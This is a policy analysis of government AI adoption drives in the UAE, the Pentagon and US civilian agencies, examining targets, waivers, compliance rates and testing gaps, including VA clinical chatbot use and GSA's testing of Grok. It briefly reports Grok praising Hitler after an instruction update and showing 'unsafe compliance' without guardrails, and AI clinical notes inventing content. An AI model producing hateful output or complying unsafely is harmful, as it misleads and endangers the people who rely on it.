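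At the retreat, Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the state oil company ADNOC, reported that its staff had built 3,000 active AI models and that use of agents had reached 80 per cent over the previous 90 days. He did not say how many of the models worked well. He listed execution speed among the lessons the company had learned.

Fifty federal entities then each received 90 days to select, design and begin implementing their own agent service, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Agencies in Australia's voluntary pilot finished none of their longer impact assessments in about the same time. A UAE ministry under orders could get its lawyers to answer faster, but it must also choose and design the service within the 90 days, which leaves little time for a serious test.

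The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs went further and each promised to convert 75 per cent of their operations and services. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that drives the programme. Other ministers will almost certainly notice that the person following their progress has publicly promised to beat the national target. Both bodies also created awards for their staff's three best agents. The ministry's award goes to agents with a measurable impact, which is better than rewarding the number of agents. The ministry also plans to run a pilot before the full launch.

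### How the 50 per cent is counted

The Cabinet has not published a formula for calculating the 50 per cent, and its description of the target has changed. In April the target covered sectors, services and operations, but by November it covered operations, services and procedures. The closest thing to a definition came from a workshop on 17 August, which the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan covered in *خارطة طريق إماراتية لتسريع تبني الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026). Organisers presented criteria for classifying a system as agentic AI and a self-assessment for checking whether a system qualifies on technical and operational grounds. The workshop's stated aims included safe and responsible use, but the self-assessment determines whether a system is an agent, not whether it is safe.

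That covers the numerator. The denominator requires a list of everything the government does, and in August officials were still working out how to compile part of it. More than 100 of them attended a workshop on 9 August to discuss how to list and classify the "strategic" tasks of federal entities, as Al Bayan reports in *"مسار العمل الحكومي الاستراتيجي" يعزز جاهزية تفعيل الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد ودعم صناعة القرار* (2026). These tasks fall into seven areas, including foresight, the measurement of government performance and policymaking, and it is hard to say what would count as half of a ministry's policymaking.

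An agency's measured adoption depends heavily on whether officials count services or transactions. Imagine an agency with ten services, one of which handles 91 per cent of its transactions while the other nine handle 1 per cent each. If it converts five of the small ones, it reaches 50 per cent of services but 5 per cent of transactions. If it converts only the large one, it reaches 10 per cent of services but 91 per cent of transactions. Counting by service therefore rewards starting with small services, which limits the harm from an early mistake. But evaluators are scarce, and the agency then needs five evaluations to cover 5 per cent of its transactions.

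The definition of conversion may also have become looser. The April plan was for autonomous models, but the strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI", according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. If a service counts as converted once an agent helps the staff who run it, the target is easier to reach and less dangerous, because a ministry could meet it without letting an agent decide anything alone. An observer who sees only the final percentage would not know which kind of conversion took place.

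The November strategy aims to cut the time that government operations take by at least 50 per cent, and also to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. The accuracy target makes more sense as a 90 per cent cut in errors. A service that gets 80 per cent of cases right would then have to reduce its errors from 20 per cent of cases to 2 per cent, whereas a literal 90 per cent improvement in accuracy would require it to get 152 per cent of cases right.

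A target like that would be valuable, but checking it takes work. The ministry needs to know its error rate before it introduces the agent, and many offices have never measured theirs. Afterwards, someone has to recheck a random sample of cases. If 150 cases contain no mistakes, the checker can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 2 per cent. But if the true rate is 1 per cent, a sample of that size has about a 78 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. A realistic check therefore takes several hundred cases per service, and the checker has to know the right answers.

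### What protects the people who use the services

The clearest published safeguards are in a design guide that the project's national committee launched on 21 August. Al Bayan describes it in *"الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تطلق دليلاً موحداً لتصميم خدمات حكومية مدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026). Under its principles, an agent explains the steps to the user, gets consent before acting, and reports what it has done. When necessary, it passes the case to a specialist employee with the full history, so the user does not have to start again. Users can also ask questions about the result, correct it or object to it.

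This gives people more control than the April talk of actions without human intervention implied. They can refuse an action they dislike, but they usually cannot tell when the agent has misread the eligibility rules. In that case, the right to object is more useful than consent, provided that an employee who can change the decision hears the objection. The published account does not name such an employee or set a time limit for a reply.

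Mohamed bin Taliah, who leads the public services part of the project, told officials at the launch that they would judge an agent by whether it completes the service and gets people what they want, not by how many messages it exchanges. This measure avoids the padding that usage targets produced at Amazon and elsewhere. But an agent that wrongly approves applications would score well on it, since applicants get what they asked for.

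None of these announcements mentions a test that an agent must pass before launch, an error rate that would stop one, or an outside auditor, though such rules may exist in internal documents. On 12 August the committee issued an operating framework meant to strengthen the project's governance and speed up progress towards the targets, according to the newspaper Al-Ittihad (*"الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تُطلق "نظام عمل مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" ودليلاً تعريفياً*, 2026). The government has promised most in health care. In May the Cabinet ordered the drafting of a federal law covering the licensing of medical AI, safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights.

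Public complaints may not make up for missing tests. Most UAE residents are foreign nationals, and many depend on a visa to stay, so they probably hesitate to challenge an official decision. That means an official who skips a test faces consequences for less of the resulting harm.

The UAE has one advantage that larger governments lack. In November the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform where federal entities develop and run agents and access models through a single gateway. The strategy aims to keep at least 90 per cent of agents and models on secure government infrastructure. A central team could test a common component once, record how every entity uses it and switch it off everywhere if it fails. But one undetected fault can also spread across the government through the shared platform. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that on 27 November officials named the first 17 companies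 and institutions to join the platform.

The next big launch is Mira, an assistant that will let people request federal services in their own words from March 2027. The Cabinet has given all federal entities further deadlines for connecting their services to it. The November announcements repeat the 50 per cent target but give no figure for how much of it the government has reached. Nearly all the public detail comes from the government and its news agency, so there is good evidence about the plans but very little about how often the agents make mistakes.

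### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's mandate is a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued on 9 January 2026. It sets the goal of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Its seven flagship projects range from giving three million personnel access to commercial models to using agents in battle management. One project covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project has a single accountable leader and monthly progress reports, and had six months to produce a first demonstration. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three further projects.

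Hegseth bases his argument on the idea that military AI is a race. He tells the department to treat adoption rates and cycle time (how long it takes to go from an idea to a fielded tool) as decisive. He writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He does not define alignment, but in AI research the word usually means that a system does what its developers and users intend, which is the natural reading here.

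The reasoning behind this claim deserves serious consideration. If a rival fields better AI first, soldiers may die because their own side was still testing. Old models have faults too, and a newer one may be harder to trick. The memo also calls for constant field experiments, with feedback "within days not years", because it assumes that people learn fastest by using a tool. It still includes some testing, since one flagship project improves combat simulation and another lets elite units test new tactics against AI.

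But the claim can be true and still not justify skipping a particular test. Suppose that being a year behind a rival would do 100 units of harm and fielding an unreliable model would do 60, so that slowness is the greater risk, as Hegseth says. If a test takes a month and removes half of the danger from the model, the delay does about 8 units of harm, a twelfth of 100, and the test prevents 30. On these invented figures, the test is worth running as long as it takes less than about three and a half months.

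The delays also don't necessarily add up. If every new model waits a month for its test, the force stays a month behind rather than falling further behind, provided that the testers keep up with releases. Hegseth could reply that war does not go so smoothly and that one month might decide a campaign. He could also point out that military tests often take much longer than a month. This is a good argument for faster tests, and for skipping some of the slow ones, but the case for skipping a quick test is weak.

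Field experiments also suit some uses of AI better than others. When an office assistant drafts a poor memo, a colleague corrects it and the developers learn from the mistake. The developers of a targeting aid that marks the wrong building get that feedback only after the building has been struck.

### What the memo changes, clause by clause

The order requires the AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release. It doesn't require every unit to switch by then. But the ability to meet this schedule becomes a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wants longer to adapt a model for military use may lose the sale.

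The rule also increases the number of retests. If three suppliers each released a new model every two months, and each model supported 20 military uses that needed testing, testers would face 30 retests a month, plus tests for any new uses. Reusing old test cases would help, but small changes can still matter. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points to a 2025 incident in which the Grok chatbot praised Hitler after its developer, xAI, updated the chatbot's written instructions.

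In his memo, Hegseth tells the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security authorisation, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. For testing, this could mean removing pointless obstacles within the process, such as a second laboratory that repeats the first one's work, or it could mean treating the tests themselves as obstacles. The memo does not specify which tests must stay, and an official under pressure to show speed has an obvious reason to choose the second reading.

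A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also receives the monthly reports on how fast projects are moving. This is the opposite of keeping testers' careers separate from adoption figures. A central board has the advantage that waivers go through a formal body instead of being granted quietly in a project office. But the memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or to check later whether they caused harm.

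The AI office is to measure how much people use each system and what "mission impact" it has. These figures will be the main basis for deciding future funding and which tools to retire. If the office measures mission impact well, unreliable tools should lose their funding, which would be a check on quality. But usage is far easier to measure, and staff can inflate it. Training exercises that make no meaningful use of AI also face a budget review.

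The department had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. It must also use models free from supplier policies that limit lawful military applications. A second primary purchasing criterion is a model's "objectivity", meaning that ideological tuning does not interfere with truthful answers. Reliability on a military task is not a primary criterion, although a model that answers truthfully is likely to be more reliable too.

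The contract clause matters for testing because suppliers sometimes forbid uses they think their model is not ready for. Without such limits, the buyer alone has to judge whether the model is fit for the job. A unit can lawfully use an unreliable tool, so the lawfulness of a use does not show that the model is fit for it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do. The department replied that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use what they buy, and that no commander can depend on a tool whose supplier may object during an operation. After talks failed in February 2026, the department labelled the company a supply-chain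 risk and Anthropic sued. Both sides have a point, since a private company is an odd choice to set ethical limits for the military but may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does.

### Which duties remain

The board cannot waive an act of Congress. Under federal law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until it has completed operational testing, in which ordinary troops try the system in realistic conditions. Many weapons and vehicles also need live-fire tests. The law of war still applies to every strike, whatever software helped to plan it. But the testing laws were written for tanks, ships and aircraft, so they usually won't cover a chatbot subscription or a monthly model update.

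Most of the rules specific to autonomous weapons are Defense Department policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review that a separate policy requires for every new weapon.

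Hegseth's memo leaves these policies in place, but on a plain reading they are non-statutory requirements that the board can waive, and the AI office must bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo. One could argue that the board cannot override a directive that reserves waivers for the deputy secretary. The directive also covers only weapons, so a model that summarises intelligence or suggests which target to look at next may fall outside the senior review, even though its mistakes can lead to the same strike.

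### A smaller test office

Hegseth had already cut the staff who would normally object to weak testing. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to review weapons programmes' trials independently and report to lawmakers. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced it by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department.

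The law still requires testing after the cut. The army, navy and air force have their own test agencies, which run most of the trials. The central office approves test plans for major programmes, checks the results and tells Congress when a system does not work. With half the staff, it can examine fewer programmes, or examine each one less closely.

Khlaaf thought the cut signalled faster adoption without the checks the Pentagon has used since the 1980s. Commenting on four contracts for commercial AI models in 2025, she said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the timescales involved. She thought the models would probably fail the normal standards for critical military systems, though she accepted that experimental projects might not need such checks. She based her prediction on public test results, which do not show how a model performs inside a military system,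 so they are better evidence that the Pentagon should test the models than that the models would fail.

### The orders of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls it a major shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, with the Pentagon among the departments involved.

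Companies can choose whether to share a model early, but when they do, the order gives testers more time. If the government receives a model 30 days before release and the Pentagon wants it in use 30 days after release, testers have up to 60 days between first access and the deadline. An early review covers only the model, so testers would still have to fit tests of each military use into the time available.

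A few days later, Trump issued a memo urging national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Protecting a model from theft is useful, but it doesn't stop the model from giving a soldier a wrong answer.

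The results of the January strategy are hard to judge from outside. Progress reports go monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, and some go quarterly to Hegseth, but the memo does not require anyone to publish them. The public therefore depends on what the department chooses to announce, and the department has more reason to announce user numbers than failed trials.

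### What each government measures

The table compares the measures in the UAE announcements with those in Hegseth's memo.

| | UAE agent programme | Pentagon AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How fast ministers and directors general apply the new standards | Deployment speed, cycle time, and days from public release to use |
| Extent of use | Share of services and operations that agents run or support | How much people use each system |
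| Benefits | Time saved, completed requests, and a 90 per cent gain in quality and accuracy | "Mission impact", which the AI office has to define |
| Errors and harm | No stated limit on errors and no public count of incidents | No stated limit on errors and no public count of incidents |
| Who does the measuring | Largely each entity's own team | The AI office |
| Cost of a poor score | A worse assessment for the minister or director general | Less money, or the end of the project |

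On paper, the UAE has the better measure of quality because it has committed to a specific number, but the Pentagon has a better way of carrying out the measurement, since a central office does it rather than the project leaders. However, that office is not neutral, because it also has to deliver new models on time.

Each government is likely to miss a different kind of error. The UAE is likely to miss wrongful approvals, because nobody has a reason to report them, whereas a person whom an agent wrongly refuses knows about the refusal and can object. The United States is likely to miss mistakes in military operations, because the people harmed may be dead or in a country it is at war with. Operators could record each time they overruled the AI and why, but the memo's measures don't include this.

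Neither government has said it will count launches that testing delayed or stopped, so an official who finds a serious fault before launch will appear in the figures only as slow.

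## Did US civilian agencies meet the safety rules attached to their AI push?

The UAE and the Pentagon told officials to move fast without setting a limit on errors. In April 2025 the White House also told US civilian agencies to speed up their use of AI, but it gave them until 3 April 2026 to put safety practices in place for their riskiest uses or stop those uses. By that date some agencies had met the rules, at least on paper. Others had gaps or published nothing, and a few uses were not covered by the rules because officials decided they were not high-impact after all.

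### What the order requires

The order is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and management for the president. OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold up adoption and to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days to promote AI. It also gave large agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for using more AI. The order set no percentage target. Agencies must share and reuse data, models and assessments of AI performance, which could save evaluators a good deal of work.

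The safety rules cover only high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers and deciding who gets federal benefits. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. It can also be high-impact if officials rely on other evidence, because OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis". OMB's memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safety practices.

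For each high-impact use, an agency must carry out seven practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks | An agency without access to the model can query it from outside, or send test data to the vendor and get results back |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely effects and costs; get comments from a reviewer; have an official sign for the risk | The reviewer works for the same agency, but must not have helped develop the system |
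| Monitoring | Keep testing, with periodic human review, to catch faults and changes | Only "where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the particular system's output | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and a fail-safe against serious harm | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate"; an existing appeals process will do |
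| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they report | "Where appropriate" |

Agencies had 365 days to document all this. If a high-impact use still fell short, the agency had to safely stop using the AI. This default is strong because an official who does nothing loses the system. But OMB named no penalty for agencies that kept using the AI anyway, and the memo gives the public no rights, so someone harmed by an untested system cannot rely on the memo in court.

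The rules also leave agencies to handle some risks largely on their own. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the guidance gave direction on two of them. The gaps included how to audit models that contain sensitive information and how to measure effects on privacy.

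An agency can keep a system running without completing every practice in three ways:

- A waiver excuses one system from one or more practices. The chief AI officer must conclude in writing that following the rule would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.
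- A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it and, where possible, people can opt out. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable.
- A determination that a use is not high-impact removes all seven duties. If the use belongs to one of the 15 presumed categories, an official must explain the decision in writing and the agency must publish a summary. OMB does not require a written explanation for other uses.

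The chief AI officer promotes adoption, oversees compliance, certifies pilots and grants waivers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports splitting these jobs, but one senior person who understands both adoption and compliance may be better at getting a safety review funded than a junior compliance team.

### What the inventories contain

Most civilian agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, analysed these lists in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69 per cent more than the year before. They labelled 445 of them high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the risk information that the Office of Management and Budget requires.

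A single missing answer makes an entry incomplete, so that figure does not mean that 85 per cent of these systems had no safeguards. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had nine fields to fill in for each use. If an agency had an 80 per cent chance of completing each of nine fields, independently of the others, about 87 per cent of its entries would still be missing something. The figure also does not distinguish an agency that tested a system and forgot to report it from one that never tested it.

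The 85 per cent figure may also largely describe work in progress, because agencies began publishing their 2025 lists in January 2026, more than two months before the deadline. Veterans Affairs alone accounted for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and it updated its entries around the deadline. If Brookings used the January version, including the update could have lowered the figure considerably.

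After the deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table shows the main results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all the practices in place; the department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | All nine fields complete for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
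| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring rules unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | One high-impact use retired after a pilot; no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements; another use relabelled |
| Energy | Two deployed high-impact uses relabelled |
| General Services Administration | Nothing ended for non-compliance; no risk levels in its inventory |
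| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | No high-impact uses identified |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No reply and no updated inventory |

Agencies complied to some extent. Labor, NASA and Veterans Affairs each reported withdrawing AI uses that did not qualify, as the order requires, even though a push for adoption discourages it. But NASA also told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, while its own inventory listed two of them as unfinished. People outside NASA could notice this discrepancy only because the inventory is public.

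Brookings' percentages imply that three of the agencies that did not reply, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security, had about 1,000 recorded uses of AI between them, more than a quarter of the federal total. Homeland Security's include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. These departments may have done the required safety work without publishing it, but the public cannot tell whether they did.

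A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this did not justify missing a deadline everyone knew about. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, added that many of the practices came from a March 2024 Biden administration memo, so agencies had had two years to adopt them.

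### Why relabelling was more common than waivers

Agencies used almost no waivers. FedScoop described one at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review, but the tool did not need a waiver because the department had already labelled it as not high-impact.

A low number of waivers could mean that agencies found the rules easy to follow, or that they relabelled systems as not high-impact instead, which takes less work. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certification every year, and it may excuse the agency from only one of the seven practices. Relabelling removes all seven, with no yearly certification. An official who wants to keep a system running therefore has little reason to ask for a waiver if they can plausibly argue that the system is not high-impact.

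Some of these changes seem justified. The uses that the Department of Energy relabelled were at its Oak Ridge laboratory and included Microsoft's Copilot for office software. Drafting emails and summarising meetings rarely decides anyone's rights, so the original label may have been too cautious. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system, which could also be reasonable, although a lost record can affect a later decision.

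Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85 per cent) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one. This does not look like mass evasion. Part of the change comes from a narrower definition. The Biden administration's label covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, while the newer one requires AI to be a principal basis for it.

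Some of the 32 downgrades are still worrying. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. This argument is convincing when the tool ranks a threat highly, since an agent then reads the report and decides what to do. It is much weaker when the tool ranks a threat so low that nobody reads the report, because the ranking is then effectively the whole reason the FBI did nothing. OMB warns that AI can create risk when it "silently declines to take an action".

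The share of AI uses that agencies labelled high-impact fell from 16.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.3 per cent in 2025. At the 2024 rate, agencies would have labelled about 600 uses high-impact in 2025, roughly 150 more than they did. Many of the new uses may be harmless office tools, which would lower the share even if agencies followed the rules. Agencies also report their own uses, and Brookings notes that some offices are unsure what to include. The fall is a reason to check the unlabelled uses, but it isn't evidence that officials hid high-impact ones.

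### The Veterans Affairs chat tools

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system for military veterans, provides the best-documented example of what an unlabelled AI use can involve. Judging by its April inventory, the VA was among the most compliant agencies. But its inspector general, a legally independent internal watchdog, had been examining two tools that were not among the 90.

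The tools are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both are general-purpose chatbots, and VA lets staff enter patients' health information into them. According to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), VA had not classified either as high-impact, so none of the seven practices applied. VA could not measure how often clinicians used the chatbots for patient care, so the inspectors examined an app where staff shared prompts, the instructions they type into a chatbot. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising care.

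VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the medical record. VA classified the tool as high-impact and applied the safeguards, including testing before deployment, even though OMB exempts many pilots. Meanwhile, clinicians were writing similar notes with a chatbot to which VA did not apply these rules.

The VA's AI leaders explained the difference by comparing the chat tools to search engines, and thought individual users should be responsible for checking the output. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine points to existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that a clinician can paste into a record. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that after an earlier warning from the inspectors, a VA official told the outlet that clinicians use AI only for support and that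 staff always make the decisions about care.

Under OMB's definition, an AI use can be high-impact even when a human makes the final decision. The argument is still a serious one, because a doctor who knows the patient may well catch an invented symptom. But a doctor who sees the patient a month later may rely on the note without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. Diagnosis and treatment are also on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. If VA had considered the chat tools under that heading and decided they were not high-impact, it would have had to explain why in writing. Its January inventory had a category for such cases, but VA listed none.

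The inspectors cite a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) to show what could go wrong. AI-written clinical notes contained invented content at a rate of 1.5 per cent, and 44 per cent of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The rate of serious inventions was therefore about 0.7 per cent. If that rate applied independently to each sentence, about 18 per cent of 30-sentence drafts would contain at least one serious invention. The study did not test VA's tools, and clinicians would correct some of the errors, so VA's own rate could be much lower or higher. VA would need pre-deployment testing and monitoring to find out.

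VA also had no good way to learn from mistakes. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the January warning, found no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspectors later searched VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI. VA also could not tell which records a chatbot had helped to write, so a nurse who found a wrong dose in a note would have reported the error without linking it to AI.

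The interviews give unusually direct evidence linking these decisions to the adoption drive. One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to cut needless oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* also linked the decisions to the drive. OMB's memo had told agencies to let officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level, but it had also asked for safeguards in proportion to the risk. VA's leaders acted on the memo's call for speed and overlooked how its call for safeguards applied to their own hospitals. Staffing probably contributed too, since VA's National AI Institute, one of two small teams coordinating AI in its health care, had three staff.

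VA accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations outright and the third in principle. It brought its patient safety centre into AI governance and plans to add an AI category to the error-reporting system. It also promised guidance on testing and monitoring chat tools in clinical use. VA aims to carry out all three recommendations by April 2027, a year after the deadline for high-impact uses.

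### What a compliance rate leaves out

Both accounts of VA can be true because a compliance rate covers only the uses that an agency has labelled high-impact. If unlabelled uses get no safeguards, the share of all high-impact uses that the rules protect is the share the agency labels multiplied by its compliance rate. For example, an agency that labels half of its high-impact uses and follows every rule for those would report 100 per cent compliance, although the rules would protect only 50 per cent of its high-impact uses.

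The compliance rate can also rise without any AI use becoming safer. Suppose an agency has ten high-impact uses and eight comply. It can raise its published rate from 80 to 100 per cent by testing the other two, stopping them or relabelling them as not high-impact.

VA's compliance rate also depends on how uses are counted. All 90 of its deployed high-impact uses had complete entries. Adding the two chat tools as two non-compliant uses would lower the rate only to 98 per cent. But each tool does many jobs, and if each of the 79 clinical prompts counted as a separate non-compliant use, the rate would be 53 per cent. That would be too harsh, since many of the prompts do similar things and OMB lets agencies streamline approvals for closely related uses. Still, counting only two uses leaves out most of what clinicians do with the tools.

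Complete entries don't prove that the tests were good, either. FedScoop checked whether VA had filled in the fields, and the inspectors examined the chat tools, not the 90 listed uses. An outside reviewer would have to read a sample of the test reports to know whether the tests would have caught a serious fault.

### Near-free chatbots and the tests of Grok

The government has also made general-purpose chatbots the easiest AI tools to buy. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiated prices for all agencies under its OneGov programme. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency per year, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google offered similar deals. In September Elon Musk's company xAI undercut them by offering its Grok models at 42 cents per agency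 for 18 months.

Agencies that buy AI through these deals must still follow M-25-21. If an agency uses a 42-cent chatbot to judge asylum claims, for example, it has to test the chatbot. But agencies are likely to leave chatbots bought for general office work unlabelled, as VA did.

GSA does test models, and it started earlier than many buyers would. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, described the method in August 2025, the month after Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. Testers tried a model with no standing instructions, then with normal ones, then with hostile ones. They passed the results to a safety board, which judged whole families of models. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, Whitman said GSA was only measuring Grok at that point, not putting it into use.

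When the xAI deal came a month later, a GSA official told FedScoop that the team had tried to reproduce the failures and that GSA had found Grok 4 usable within its safety guidelines. GSA said agencies could order it immediately. But Grok was missing from USAi, the GSA platform where agencies can try models before they buy. GSA said that a model's absence was not a final decision.

Five months later, Grok was still missing. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who attribute this largely to safety concerns. A GSA team had sent top officials a report that found Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule".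 GSA calls a purchasing catalogue a "schedule", so he probably meant that agencies could keep buying it.

GSA's two findings may both be right, because a model can behave acceptably with careful instructions and filters but badly without them. The September clearance would then hold for agencies that configure Grok well, and the later report would show the risk of not doing so. Buyers need to know both findings, but the team sent its report to GSA's leaders, not to every agency that could place an order. The evidence is also limited because the clearance comes from an unnamed official and the later account from anonymous sources.

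The near-free period is ending. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three of the AI deals were about to expire, and that OpenAI's new deal, which runs through 2028, charges by use. This gives managers a reason to ask whether each use is worthwhile, although staff have had a year to come to depend on the product.

Meanwhile, help with testing has grown. In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing centre within the standards institute NIST. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* says the agreement will support evaluation on USAi. GSA says CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. ExecutiveGov reports that the plans also include guidelines for assessment before deployment and tools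 for measuring performance afterwards.

Testing in real workflows is the part most relevant to cases like VA's, because a general benchmark would not show how a chatbot summarises a veteran's medication history. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026). But CAISI has a small budget, so it can probably provide testing methods more easily than people to run the tests.

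### What agencies learned from buying AI

Agencies could also make up for scarce testers by learning from one another's purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined whether they do, using 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, GSA and VA that covered 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the results can't be used to estimate a government-wide rate. The contracts predate M-25-21, although GAO checked the departments' policies as late as September 2025.

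None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, and officials said their policies did not require it. VA, for instance, had tried a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. It dropped the tool in January 2023 because the improvement did not justify the cost. That was a sound use of a trial. But VA wrote down no lessons from it, even though it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

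Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues elsewhere who might use the same contract. Another FEMA team needed AI quickly to help communities plan for disasters, so it used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one. As a result, the team could not require the vendor to carry out further tests after the award. FEMA had stopped using both systems by February 2026.

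FEMA's planning team chose a faster contract to meet a deadline and so gave up its power to demand tests, though no one had decided to skip testing. But VA leaders told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is out of date. Agencies can also receive AI they didn't request. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor later added a chatbot. A buyer that has set no requirements for a feature has no agreed standard to test it against.

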